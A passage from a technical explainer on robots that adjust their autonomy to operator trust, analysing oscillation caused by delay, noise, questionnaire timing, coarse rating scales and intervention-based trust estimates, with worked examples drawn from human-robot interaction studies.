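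The level of autonomy also switched rapidly in an experiment in *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015), when the human's input and the machine's were far apart. The switching stopped 9.3 seconds into the recording, when the experimenters turned on a filter that made the level change gradually. The filter in effect replaced the switch with a smooth rule, so the critical delay applies again.

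### False switching from noise

A robot can also change mode repeatedly when trust isn't changing at all. Suppose the operator's trust stays at 0.55 in both modes, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The threshold is half a standard deviation below the true value, so about 31% of readings fall on the wrong side of it. Two successive readings call for different modes if one is on the wrong side and the other is not, which has a probability of

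2 × 0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.43

About 43% of readings therefore change the robot's mode. If the robot instead averages nine readings for each decision, the standard deviation of the error falls to a third. Then 7% of the averages land on the wrong side of the threshold, and about 12% of decisions change the mode. The robot also makes only a ninth as many decisions, so with a reading every 20 seconds, mode changes fall from 77 an hour to between two and three. However, each decision then takes three minutes of readings, which is a serious drawback if trust really does change.

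*Eureka* (2026) identifies the same problem in software agents that switch between a general-purpose and a specialised way of working. If one threshold governs the switch in both directions, a small error in the estimated benefit can make the system switch back and forth repeatedly.

This switching is not instability in the strict sense, because no disturbance grows. An error in one reading does not affect the next, and the operator's trust stays constant. The mode would change just as often if the robot were disconnected and the program only printed its decisions.

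Noise does more harm the closer trust is to the switching threshold of 0.5. At a trust level of 0.7, only about 4% of single readings would change the mode. At exactly 0.5, half would, and averaging more readings would not help, because the average is equally likely to fall on either side. Corrective feedback makes this worse because the two-mode robot pushes trust towards 0.5 from both directions, keeping it where sensor readings are least reliable for choosing a mode.

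### Noise can hide a feedback oscillation

The effects of noise and delay are not simply additive. *Smooth enlargement of human standing sway by instability*, a study of balance, points out that noise can blur a threshold so that on-off feedback acts gradually.

Suppose the two-mode robot takes a reading every second, again with independent errors of 0.1. It would be in its high-autonomy mode 31% of the time at a trust level of 0.45, half the time at 0.5, and 69% of the time at 0.55. Trust changes too slowly to follow each mode change, so it responds to the share of time spent in each mode. The robot then behaves roughly as if it had a smooth rule with a loop gain of 2.4, for which the critical delay is about 55 seconds. A delay of 20 seconds would therefore no longer sustain a regular swing. Any delay is enough to sustain one only when the noise is small compared with the swing.

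Averaging nine readings removes most of the noise, but it also raises the effective loop gain to about 7 and cuts the critical delay to about 14 seconds. A designer who averaged the readings to stop false switching could therefore see a slower, regular oscillation appear. Leaving the noise in is not a practical alternative, because the robot would try to change mode about every two seconds. The calculation is approximate, and experimenters have yet to test it with trust.

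The usual remedy for repeated switching is a gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering autonomy, or a minimum time in each mode. Either makes the robot slower to respond when trust really changes. A gap also does not end a feedback oscillation. *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019) shows that adding a gap to a corrective switch can itself create a sustained swing. With a 20-second delay, thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 would widen the robot's swing to between 0.38 and 0.62.

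### Telling feedback from noise

The number of mode changes doesn't reliably show whether delay or noise caused them. The robot with a 20-second delay and no noise changes mode about 100 times an hour, and the robot with noisy estimates and steady trust does so 77 times. An engineer who guesses the wrong cause may make the problem worse. For example, averaging more readings to reduce noise adds delay, which can worsen an oscillation that delay caused.

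One way to test whether noise or feedback causes the switching is to stop the live trust estimate from controlling the robot's mode. The robot instead sets its mode from estimates recorded in an earlier session, ideally one with long stretches on one side of the threshold. The program still computes the live estimate and logs each mode change it would have ordered. If noise caused the switching, the logged changes continue much as before. If feedback caused it, they lose their regular timing and follow the modes set by the recording. For example, during a long stretch in the high-autonomy mode, trust falls towards 0.2 and the live estimate stops crossing the threshold.

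Replaying old data through the switching rule without a live operator can miss a feedback oscillation. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had a program compare a robot's speed towards its goal with the speed expected from an ideal planner. When a running average of the shortfall exceeded 0.07 metres per second, the program switched control from the operator to the robot or back. They tuned the program on recordings of earlier runs to make it switch when the operators had chosen to. In a live pilot, the tuned program switched so often that they abandoned it.

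Chiou and colleagues blamed oversensitivity. Feedback may have contributed, because a live switch changes the speeds used in the next decision, while a switch proposed during a replay cannot change how the robot moves. The running average may also have included shortfalls from before the switch, so it would have been slow to reflect the performance of whoever had just taken over. Their replacement program also took some account of context, ignoring a large shortfall while the robot was reversing, on the assumption that the driver was backing out of trouble.

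The timing of the mode changes gives a second test. With independent errors and steady trust, the robot most often stays in a mode for just one reading, and longer stays are progressively less common. In a feedback oscillation, the stays cluster around one length, which is 35 seconds in the example with a 20-second delay. To see this cluster, the engineer needs readings much closer together than the length of a typical stay.

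A preferred period is good evidence of feedback but does not prove that the oscillation sustains itself. Noise can keep restarting swings that would otherwise die out, as in the smooth version of the inspection robot, where each peak is 54% as high as the last. *Fluctuation-driven Turing patterns* (2010) discusses the same problem in animal populations, where wolverine numbers probably cycle because of noise and lynx and hare numbers probably cycle by themselves. Noise-driven cycles soon lose their rhythm, while self-sustaining ones keep it. The difference is less clear in people. Even in Longtin and Milton's pupil loop, the period varied from one cycle to the next, mostly because the areas the pupil was heading for kept shifting.

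The third test is to add delay. If the two-mode robot waits an extra 10 seconds before acting on each estimate, the period of a feedback oscillation increases from 70 to 100 seconds. Noise-driven switches remain as frequent but happen 10 seconds later.

In *Assessing visual delays using pupil oscillations*, Mulligan ran this kind of test on three people at NASA. Screen brightness followed each person's pupil area after an adjustable delay. For each second of added delay, the period of the pupil's oscillation grew by between 1.96 and 2.39 seconds, against a prediction of 2. A loop with no other source of lag would have a slope of 2, because half a period would equal the delay. The robot's period grows by about 3 seconds per second of delay because trust also takes time to return to the threshold after each mode change, and a longer delay lets it move further away. When the delayed signal instead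 controlled the contrast of a striped pattern, no oscillation appeared, perhaps because pupils respond too weakly to contrast to close the loop.

A test of how delay affects switching should add the delay by simply waiting before using each trust estimate. Averaging over more readings would also add delay, but it would reduce the noise too, so any change in switching could come from the longer delay or the lower noise.

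## Questionnaires and the time between them

The most direct way to find out how much operators trust a robot is to ask them. Their answers need less interpretation than a glance or an attempt to take control, and researchers often use these answers to train programs that estimate trust from other signals. But operators can answer only now and then, and the robot has to keep acting between answers.

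A questionnaire acts as a sensor for a robot that adjusts its autonomy. It has a sampling interval, a resolution and a measurement error. Unlike a camera or a heart-rate monitor, it also distracts the operator from the job.

### Four ways to ask

The most thorough method is a full scale, a set of questions about the robot whose answers the researcher combines into one score. The most frequently used published scale in Kohn, de Visser and colleagues' review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) has 12 questions, and another has 40. Such scales are too long to answer during the task, so researchers usually give them after a block of trials or at the end of the experiment. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues used the 12-question scale after each run of a real robot through a slalom course. They looked for other measures because surveys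 are invasive and tend to disrupt the work.

A score at the end of a run can also miss what happened during it. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) found that ratings after a run did not show the trust people had lost when the robot became unreliable early on. They also found that trust has inertia. In the inspection robot's model, a dip in trust shrinks to 2% of its original size after four minutes of good driving, so even a perfectly accurate rating at the end would barely reflect it.

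Asking a single question during the task gives more frequent readings. Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, asked people in a driving simulator every 25 seconds how much they trusted the vehicle, on a scale from 0 to 10. They took the interval from earlier work by Desai's group to avoid overwhelming the participants. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), participants rated their trust after each of 100 house searches with a drone. The task took 51.5 minutes on average, or about 31 seconds per rating. Rindfuss and colleagues paused their task every 45 seconds for a rating on a slider.

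An even shorter question is whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last report. Kohn and colleagues call this dynamic reporting. It interrupts the task very little, and the buttons in the user study by Williams and colleagues use this method.

The operator can also decide when to answer. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), people could move a trust slider below the video feed from a simulated robot arm whenever they liked. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019), 19 people entered their trust level in real time during simulated drives.

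The table compares the four methods as sensors. The step sizes are on the 0-to-1 trust scale.

| Method | Typical interval | Smallest step | Main source of error | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scale | One session or block | Very small, because the score combines many answers | Changes during the session don't show | The task stops for 12 or more questions |
| Single rating on a schedule | 25 to 45 s | 0.01 on a slider, 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale | A single answer is noisy | A brief pause or a look at another screen |
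| "More", "same" or "less" | At will, or when prompted | 0.05 in Williams and colleagues' study | Errors add up from one report to the next | One button press |
| Slider open at any time | The operator decides | 0.01 | Silence is ambiguous | Small, unless the operator forgets the task to adjust it |

### How wrong is one answer?

Few studies measure the error in a single trust rating, but *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026) provides indirect evidence from two experiments with an industrial robot. Participants rated two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", on a five-point scale. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.89.

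If both statements measure the same thing and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.71 means that error accounts for 29% of the variance in each answer, and a correlation of 0.89 means that it accounts for 11%. The standard deviation of the error is the square root of that share, or 33% to 54% of the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, a single answer would typically be off by about 0.07 to 0.11. This estimate is rough because trusting a robot and relying on it are not quite the same, which makes the error look larger, and a bad mood can lower both answers, which makes it look smaller.

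A rating may also depend on things other than the robot's performance. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports an experiment in which 75 people did a memory test with an automated assistant and rated their trust in it after each of 40 trials. Their ratings fell further after the assistant's errors if they also ended up with the wrong answer, and rose more after its correct answers if they would have failed without it. These swings may well be real changes in trust, but a robot that attributed them to its own driving would be wrong, and the swings could persist for as long as the operator was performing badly.

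Mistakes accumulate in dynamic reporting because each report is relative to the previous one. Suppose one press in ten is wrong by a step of 0.05, at random in either direction. After 40 presses, or half an hour at one press every 45 seconds, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The program therefore needs an occasional absolute rating to start again from, and Williams and colleagues gave their participants a 14-question scale before each session.

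Kohn and colleagues describe a two-question survey that asks people how much they trust a machine and how confident they are in that rating. Many researchers drop the second question, but a robot could use the answer to give less weight to trust ratings that people are unsure of.

### Acting on the last answer

The robot keeps using the last answer until the next one arrives. On average, the answer it is using is half an interval old, which accounts for the 10 seconds of waiting in the inspection robot's delay.

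The average age isn't enough to predict whether autonomy will swing. For that, it helps to follow the robot from one answer to the next. Suppose the operator answers accurately every h seconds and the robot adjusts its share of the route immediately. Let x be the gap between trust and its resting level of 0.6 at the moment of an answer. The robot holds that answer for the whole interval, so during that time trust moves towards a level that is −Kx away from 0.6. After h seconds, a fraction a = e^(−h/τ) of the distance to that level remains. The gap at the next answer is therefore

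−Kx + a(x + Kx) = [a − K(1 − a)] x

Each interval multiplies the gap between trust and its resting level by a − K(1 − a). If this factor is between 0 and 1, trust returns smoothly to its resting level. If it is between −1 and 0, trust overshoots that level at each answer, but by less each time. If it is below −1, the overshoot grows with each answer.

For example, suppose the interval is 30 seconds, K is 3 and τ is 60 seconds. If the operator's trust is 0.7, the robot takes on harder stretches and trust starts to fall towards 0.3. After 30 seconds, trust has fallen 39% of the way, to 0.54. The robot then takes on easier stretches, and trust climbs above 0.6 again. The multiplier is −0.57, so after each interval trust is on the opposite side of 0.6 and 57% as far from it as before.

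The multiplier reaches zero at an interval of τ ln((K + 1)/K), which is about 17 seconds for the inspection robot. With longer intervals, the robot's autonomy alternates between too much and too little. The multiplier reaches −1 at τ ln((K + 1)/(K − 1)), or about 42 seconds. Beyond that, the swings grow until they reach the limits at 0 and 1. Both intervals are proportional to τ. With the time constants from the user study by Williams and colleagues, the second interval at K = 3 would be about 24 seconds for the group whose trust changed fastest and nearly four minutes for the largest group.

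The robot's swings already grow when it asks every 42 seconds, though judging by the average age alone, asking every 80 seconds would seem safe. The critical constant delay is 41 seconds, which is the average age for an interval of 82 seconds. Treating the wait as a constant delay of half the interval works well only if the robot gets many readings during each swing. At the 42-second limit it gets just two, one near each extreme.

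The inspection robot described earlier asks every 20 seconds, averages two answers and has 10 seconds of other delays. Approximating these as a constant delay of 30 seconds errs on the safe side, because it overstates the oscillation. With the constant delay, each peak is 54% as high as the previous one, but calculating the robot's behaviour answer by answer gives about 29%. The robot gets about six readings per swing, and averaging two of them spreads its correction over time.

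### Answers that take effect one interval late

A robot may not be able to act on an answer right away. For example, it might finish the stretches it has already planned and use the answer only when the next question comes up. The gap at the next answer then depends on the last two gaps:

x(n+1) = a x(n) − K(1 − a) x(n−1)

A solution that is multiplied by the same number z at each step must satisfy z² − az + K(1 − a) = 0. When the roots of this equation are complex, trust swings. Each root then has magnitude √(K(1 − a)), so the swings grow when K(1 − a) is above 1. For the inspection robot, this happens when the intervals between questionnaires are longer than τ ln(K/(K − 1)), or about 24 seconds.

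Asking every 25 seconds, as Ayoub and colleagues did, would therefore be safe if the robot acted on each answer immediately, but slightly too slow if each answer took effect one interval late. Asking every 45 seconds would be too slow either way. These researchers chose their intervals to measure trust, not to control a robot, so their schedules may be too slow for a robot that adjusts its own autonomy.

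### Adjusting autonomy once per session

Adjusting the robot's autonomy only after each session, based on a full trust scale, doesn't prevent overcorrection. When the interval between adjustments is much longer than τ, trust has time to settle at the level set by the robot's share of the route. This means a is close to zero and the multiplier is close to −K, so the robot overcorrects in full.

Suppose the operator's score after a half-hour session is 0.65, slightly above the resting level. The inspection robot drives 65% of the route in the next session, which lowers trust to 0.45. It then drives 45% in the following session, and trust rises to its upper limit of 1. From then on, the robot alternates between driving the whole route in one session and none of it in the next. With such a long interval, the swings die out only if K is below 1.

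These numbers come from applying the simple model far from its resting level, so the extreme values are doubtful. The direction of the error holds more generally. A full scale has the smallest error of the four methods, but the robot acts on each score for the longest time.

### Noise grows before the swings do

Errors in the ratings make trust oscillate well before the 42-second limit. When an operator rates their trust too high by an amount n, the robot takes on too much for one interval, which lowers trust by K(1 − a)n at the next answer. The multiplier then determines how long the effect lasts. When it is close to −1, the effect of each error alternates between lowering and raising trust for many intervals, and the effects of new errors add to it.

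Suppose the errors are independent and small enough that the limits at 0 and 1 don't matter. Call the multiplier m. The standard deviation of trust settles at

K(1 − a) / √(1 − m²)

times the standard deviation of the rating errors. The table gives the results for the inspection robot when each answer takes effect immediately.

| Interval | Multiplier | Effect on a gap in trust | Fluctuation in trust relative to rating error |
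|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.39 | Fades without overshoot | 0.5 |
| 20 s | −0.13 | Overshoots slightly, then almost gone | 0.9 |
| 30 s | −0.57 | Alternates and fades | 1.4 |
| 40 s | −0.95 | Alternates and barely fades | 4.5 |
| 45 s | −1.11 | Alternates and grows | Keeps growing |

With a rating error of 0.02, the operator's actual trust would fluctuate by about 0.01 at an interval of 10 seconds and by 0.09 at 40 seconds. The robot would be stable in both cases, but an engineer reading the log from the 40-second case would see the robot's autonomy alternate for minutes at a time and could easily conclude that the feedback was unstable.

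Halving the steepness of the allocation rule would cut K to 1.5 and raise the limit from 42 to 97 seconds. At an interval of 40 seconds, the fluctuation in trust would fall from 4.5 times the rating error to 0.75 times. For a robot that has to rely on questionnaires, a less steep rule could therefore reduce the fluctuation more than a better questionnaire could.

### When the scale is too coarse

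A scale with too few steps can keep autonomy changing even when the operator answers carefully. On a five-point scale, the answers nearest to the inspection robot's resting level of 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.75. An operator whose trust is just below 0.625 answers 0.5, and the robot then drives so well that trust rises toward 0.9. Once trust passes 0.625, the operator answers 0.75, the robot takes on much harder stretches, and trust falls toward 0.15. Asking more often doesn't help, because trust can't settle under either answer.

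This is the same switching threshold that robots with two modes have, but here the questionnaire creates it. A finer scale makes the jumps smaller but doesn't always remove them, because trust can settle only if an available answer is close enough to the resting level. In the model, the answer has to be within 1/(2(K + 1)) of a step, which is an eighth of a step when K is 3. If the resting level were equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, the chance of an answer being that close would be one in four.

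On a slider with steps of 0.01, the resulting swing would be too small to matter, and with steps of 0.05 it would be tolerable for most jobs. A robot that adjusts its autonomy should therefore measure trust with a slider rather than five boxes, even though the slider's last digit is mostly noise. Some noise even helps, because it blurs the boundary between two answers.

### Asking only when something has changed

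Questions at fixed intervals waste the operator's attention while trust is steady and can come too late when it changes. Event-triggered sampling instead takes a new reading only when the last one has become too inaccurate.

The framework that Williams and colleagues published in 2024 applies this idea to a commander and a group of robots. One sampler sends the robots' status to the commander, and another sends the commander's instructions to the robots. Each holds its last value until that value is sufficiently out of date and a minimum time has passed since the last update. Without the minimum, a sampler could in principle update infinitely many times in a finite time.

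In the simulated search, the published formulas trigger a new instruction on how widely the robots should spread out when the error in the old instruction reaches about a third of the remaining distance to the final spread. The allowed error therefore shrinks as the spread nears its final value. As the commander's trust settled, the instruction sampler triggered less often than it would have on a fixed schedule. The status sampler kept triggering because the robots were constantly moving along their search path.

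Williams and colleagues also proved a stability theorem. Under its assumptions, the whole system approaches its resting state from any starting point if the minimum intervals of both samplers are short enough. The theorem doesn't give how short the intervals must be for a particular robot, and Williams and colleagues note that the assumptions are hard to check for all but the simplest systems.

One of those assumptions severely limits the theorem's use for studying oscillation, because it requires a disturbance of either sign to shrink in one pass around the loop. For the inspection robot, this would roughly mean a K below 1, where no interval between questionnaires can make a swing grow. The multiplier, but not the theorem, shows that a robot with a K of 3 can be stable if it asks often enough.

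The simulation tested minimum intervals of 0.1, 1 and 20 seconds. Performance and trust settled at their resting values with the two shorter intervals, but not with the 20-second one.

This does not demonstrate that slow trust measurements cause oscillation. Simulated trust had a time constant of 2 seconds, so 20 seconds was ten time constants, which would be ten minutes for the inspection robot. The samplers also carried status reports and instructions, not trust ratings.

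The failure at 20 seconds may have come from missed survivors rather than oscillation. In the published equations, the program updates the record of found survivors only when it takes a status sample, so robots that pass a survivor between two samples can fail to register the find. With samples 20 seconds apart, they probably missed some, which would have kept performance and trust below their resting values. A growing oscillation is also unlikely because the loop gain in this simulation is a few hundredths.

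### Who notices that trust has changed?

Event-triggered sampling works for a status report because the program can compare the current status with the last one it sent. It cannot do this with trust, because it does not have the current level until the operator reports it. The operator therefore has to notice the change and decide that it is worth reporting.

If operators did this perfectly, the method would suit the inspection robot well. Suppose the operator reports whenever trust has moved by 0.05, and the robot responds at once. In the model, trust could end up swinging between 0.025 above its resting level and 0.025 below it, with a report at each end. The reports would come about every 42 seconds, the same interval at which a fixed schedule reaches its limit. But the swing would stay at 0.05, because a larger one would immediately trigger another report.

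Dekarske and colleagues' experiment suggests that people don't report in this way. In it, 65 students told a robot arm on a simulated space station where to place coloured blocks. The screen showed which of two "algorithms" the robot was using. One always placed the blocks correctly, and the other misplaced half of them. The instructions asked participants to adjust the trust slider throughout, but emphasised the sorting task and left the ratings optional.

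Participants moved the slider in 556 of 2,061 grasps, or 27%. Ratings fell by an average of 15 points out of 100 with the unreliable algorithm and rose by 16 with the reliable one, so they reflected differences in performance. The timing of the ratings was less helpful, as most came during the last of the four grasps in each trial. In the fitted model, the rate at which people gave ratings rose about sevenfold once the robot had put down its block in the first three grasps, and about tenfold in the last. The level of trust and the robot's success had practically no effect on the timing.

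Participants tended to report at a convenient moment. A grasp lasted about 20 seconds, so they gave a rating about every 75 seconds, and they often waited until the end of the trial. That interval would be too long for the inspection robot's gain and time constant. The limit for fixed intervals doesn't apply exactly to irregular ones, but gaps of more than a minute would allow large overshoots.

A lack of reports is also hard to interpret. An operator who hasn't touched the slider for two minutes may be content with the robot, or may be too busy because the robot has just run into trouble. One compromise is to pause after 45 seconds without a report, as Williams and colleagues did in their user study, so that participants had to confirm when nothing had changed.

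Another compromise is to ask after events that are likely to change trust. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving-simulator study, people gave a spoken rating from 1 to 7 eight times per drive, and the timing depended partly on when the automation had last failed. The review *Trust in automated vehicles* likewise recommends that researchers predict when trust might change and plan their measurements around those moments.

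A robot that copied this would have to avoid asking too soon. In the inspection robot's model, five seconds after a change in performance, trust has moved only 8% of the way to its new level. If the robot asked then and didn't ask again for a while, it would keep using a figure close to the old level while trust continued to change. People whose trust drops suddenly after a mistake would give a more useful answer, but their trust might recover soon afterwards, which would also leave the robot with an outdated figure.

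### Why not simply ask more often?

In the model, asking operators to rate their trust every few seconds solves almost all the problems of delay and noise. At an interval of 5 seconds, trust in the inspection robot returns smoothly to its resting level and fluctuates by only a third of the rating error. If operators could answer without effort and with independent errors each time, there would be little reason to measure trust in any other way.

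The most obvious obstacle to asking often is the burden on the operator. If an answer takes 3 seconds, asking every 45 seconds uses 7% of the operator's time, and asking every 10 seconds uses 30%. Kohn and colleagues warn that stopping to fill in a scale can change the nature of the task and make people perform worse. Ayoub and colleagues consider it impractical to keep asking drivers for ratings on a real road. Rindfuss and colleagues described their slider as minimally disruptive, but they asked only one question every 45 seconds, and their task paused while people answered, which a robot halfway round a wet corner can't always do.

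Interruptions could also affect trust through the operator's performance. In the memory experiment, a mistake by the assistant lowered trust more when the person also got the final answer wrong. An operator who misses something because of a question on the screen may likewise blame the robot for the result. Questions meant to track trust would then lower it, though this is a guess based on a different task.

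Frequent questions may also get careless answers. There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens with trust ratings, but its effect on the loop can be calculated. Suppose the inspection robot asks every 10 seconds, and a bored operator thinks about the question only every fourth time and otherwise repeats the last answer. The robot then gets new information only every 40 seconds. Its multiplier becomes −0.95 instead of 0.39, and rating errors produce fluctuations in trust 4.5 times their size instead of half their size. The timing of the answers would not reveal the problem, because they would still arrive every 10 seconds.

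Remembering the last answer also makes errors less independent. Someone who has just rated their trust as 7 out of 10 may repeat the 7 to be consistent, so more ratings reduce the noise by less than the formula predicts. More ratings also don't correct the error when someone always rates too high. That error keeps trust below its resting level however often the robot asks.

Whether asking people about their trust changes it is an open question. Dekarske and colleagues thought that people become aware of their trust mainly when someone asks about it or when something unexpected happens. As a precaution, they avoided prompts and didn't return the slider to the middle between trials, because resetting it might have prompted people to give a rating. The experiment had no comparison group that was asked regularly.

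The operator's rating changes what a trust-gated robot does, which was largely not the case in these experiments. One of Dekarske and colleagues' participants reported moving the slider to test whether it affected the robot. It didn't, but on the inspection robot it would, and an operator would soon learn that a lower rating makes the robot hand back the difficult stretches. They might then give a low rating because they wanted to drive, or a high one because they were busy. Using the slider to control autonomy could work well, and might even be better than estimating trust, but the readings would no longer measure trust, as the model assumes they do.

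## Interventions and other operator actions as a measure of trust

An operator's actions can indicate trust. People tend to watch a robot closely and take over early when they distrust it, and to leave it alone when they trust it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) explains that people make themselves vulnerable to a robot by not stopping it when it does something unexpected, or by not watching it at all, so both watching and stopping should become rarer as trust grows. A program can estimate trust from logged takeovers without asking the operator questions or giving them extra work.

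The intervention rate is how often the operator takes over, corrects or stops the robot when it has not asked for help. A program can count interventions per minute or per opportunity.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) estimated how strongly interventions depend on trust, using data from 33 people who supervised a simulated robot arm on wheels as it collected objects from grocery shelves. The supervisors could interrupt any attempt and collect the object themselves with a joystick. The fitted model treats trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. When obstacles blocked the direct path to an object, people let the robot continue in 94% of attempts at high trust and 43% at low trust. When the path was clear, the figures were 100% and 97%. The model used no trust ratings, but its probability of high trust rose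 with the ratings people gave, which supports interpreting the hidden state as trust.

### What else makes people step in

Difficulty affected the intervention rate more than trust did. Participants interrupted 18.5% of the robot's attempts on hard objects and 0.6% of those on easy ones, a thirtyfold difference. On hard objects, they were about ten times as likely to interrupt when their trust was low as when it was high. A program that estimated trust from interventions but ignored difficulty would therefore record a loss of trust whenever the task became harder.

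How often an operator interrupts also depends on the stakes. Participants earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed and got nothing when they interrupted. If p is the operator's estimate of the robot's chance of success, leaving it alone earns 3p − 4(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. The threshold would have been 77% if participants had lost 10 points for a failure, or 29% if they had instead lost 2 points for interrupting. An operator with the same opinion of the robot could therefore interrupt often under one set of rules and hardly ever under another. In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted for their table-clearing robot, interventions likewise fell more steeply with trust when the object was riskier to drop.

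Supervisors may also be too busy to step in. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) models interruptions as depending on trust and on how engaged the supervisor is in a second, target-tracking task. People differ in what their choices depend on. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, fitted a separate model to each of 20 people in a driving simulator, using second-by-second records of whether the automation was on. If someone's choices depend only on workload, even a perfect record of their takeovers contains no direct information about trust.

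Skill can push the rate either way, because a skilled operator spots trouble sooner but may also give the robot clearer instructions.

### Counting takes longer than trust takes to change

Suppose the inspection robot's operator intervenes once a minute on average when trust is at its resting level of 0.6. If interventions occur independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given period has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean. When the program expects to count N interventions, the relative error of the estimated rate is therefore

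√N / N = 1/√N

An error of 20% requires 25 interventions, which take 25 minutes to collect. On average, they are 12.5 minutes old.

To convert this into an error in trust, suppose the intervention rate is proportional to 1 minus trust, so the operator intervenes half as often at a trust level of 0.8 as at 0.6. At a trust level of 0.6, a 20% error in the rate then becomes an error of 0.08 in trust. These assumptions are again illustrative.

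| Counting window | Average age | Interventions expected | Error in the rate | Error in trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 s | 41 s | 1.4 | 86% | 0.34 |
| 4 min | 2 min | 4 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 25 min | 12.5 min | 25 | 20% | 0.08 |
| 100 min | 50 min | 100 | 10% | 0.04 |

The average age of the data in an 82-second window equals the inspection robot's critical delay. Even if trust stayed at 0.6, about a quarter of these windows would contain no interventions, and the program would then estimate trust as 1.

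With a 25-minute window, the average age of the data is 18 times the critical delay, but this does not always make autonomy oscillate. A robot that counts for 25 minutes, adjusts its share and then starts a new count overcorrects fully, like a robot that adjusts once per session.

If the program instead keeps a running count of the past 25 minutes, the swings do not grow. The critical delay applies to a single fixed delay, whereas a long running average largely cancels any swing shorter than the window. In the model with a loop gain of 3, swings do not grow with a running window of any length, even when the operator's reaction, the computation and the mode change add another 10 seconds of delay.

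The running count is stable but very slow. Suppose a leak again lowers the level of trust the robot deserves by 0.2. Even without counting error, trust falls about 0.16 below its old level and is still 0.1 below it after seven minutes. With an estimate that is 30 seconds old, trust never falls more than 0.09 below that level.

Real interventions are also unlikely to be independent. An operator who has just corrected the robot may watch it more closely and soon correct it again. If interventions always came in pairs, the program would need 50 interventions for the same accuracy.

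### A robot with less control gets less evidence

The allocation rule also changes the measurement it depends on. Suppose the inspection robot's share of the route falls from 60% to 10%. The operator can interrupt only while the robot is driving, so collecting 25 interventions takes at least 150 minutes instead of 25 minutes. It would probably take longer, because the robot keeps only the easiest stretches. The estimate is therefore most out of date when the robot has to decide whether to take work back.

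Counting interventions per minute can create a feedback loop even when trust is constant. Suppose the operator's trust stays at 0.6 while the robot's share of the driving drops by half for some other reason. The operator has half as much robot driving to interrupt, so interventions per minute fall by at least half and the trust estimate rises to 0.8 or more. The robot then drives more of the route, interventions increase and the estimate falls again. Counting interventions per opportunity removes this effect, as long as the program also accounts for difficulty.

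In the shelf-clearing task, Mangalindan and colleagues' trust-aware robot attempts hard objects alone only when its estimated probability of high trust is above 0.73. Below that threshold, it asks for help with hard objects and attempts only easy ones, so it can lose almost all its evidence about trust at once. When the robot asked for help, people took over whether their trust was high or low, so the takeover gave no information. Easy objects provide little evidence because people nearly always let the robot handle them.

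The estimate still recovers, because in the fitted model asking for help repairs trust. Each request for help with a hard object has a 0.13 probability of changing low trust to high, while success on an easy object changes nothing. Under the published update rule, one interruption on a hard object lowers the estimate from its initial value of 0.82 to 0.57. Four requests for help then raise it above 0.73, and the robot attempts the next hard object even though no action by the operator has confirmed that trust has recovered.

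The probability of 0.13 has a stated uncertainty of 0.17, so asking for help may not repair trust at all. An operator whose trust was still low would probably interrupt the next attempt, and the robot would go back to asking for help. Its autonomy could then keep rising and falling while trust stayed constant. This cycle follows from the fitted numbers but was not observed in the experiment.

The drivers in Jeevanandam and Jain's study could turn the automation on or off whenever it was available, so their choices were informative about their trust in both modes. A robot could get some of the same benefit by letting the operator hand work back to it at any time. It could also ask for a trust rating when it is doing little of the work, since there are then few interventions to observe.

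### Updating after every opportunity

A program can update its trust estimate after every opportunity to intervene, instead of waiting for 25 interventions. It can count an attempt in which the operator doesn't intervene as evidence of trust.

Mangalindan and colleagues' figures show how much each attempt can reveal. Suppose high and low trust are equally likely at first. If the supervisor leaves the robot alone on a hard object, the probability of high trust becomes

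0.94 / (0.94 + 0.43) ≈ 0.69

Three such attempts in a row raise it to 0.91, if trust does not change in the meantime. A single interruption then brings it back to about 0.52. About 26 uninterrupted attempts on easy objects would provide as much evidence as one on a hard object.

This method can be much faster than counting. If the inspection robot reached a tight corner every 10 seconds, it could collect three pieces of evidence in 30 seconds. In the shelf-clearing experiment, people completed 71 trials in about an hour, so three hard objects in a row would have taken roughly two and a half minutes.

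Using interventions to measure trust assumes that the operator was watching and able to step in. An operator who is busy with another screen will leave the robot alone regardless of how much they trust it. *Trust-Aware Planning* treats not watching as a sign of trust, but an operator may also stop watching because of a second task.

The program also needs an estimate of how likely this operator is to intervene at each level of trust, for this task and these stakes. Mangalindan and colleagues pooled their participants' data, and their 43% figure for low trust has an uncertainty of 15 percentage points. Within that range, one hard attempt without an intervention could raise the probability of high trust from 0.5 to between 0.62 and 0.77.

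Successive decisions also have to be independent apart from the effect of trust. An operator who decides to let the robot finish a corridor makes one decision, even if the corridor has three corners. Jeevanandam and Jain's one-second readings have the same limitation, because a driver who leaves the switch alone for a minute produces 60 identical readings.

An operator's intervention may affect trust as well as reveal it. In the model fitted in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, trust falls after an interruption, so a program that treats a takeover only as a measurement of trust would miss this further drop.

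### Response times and movement

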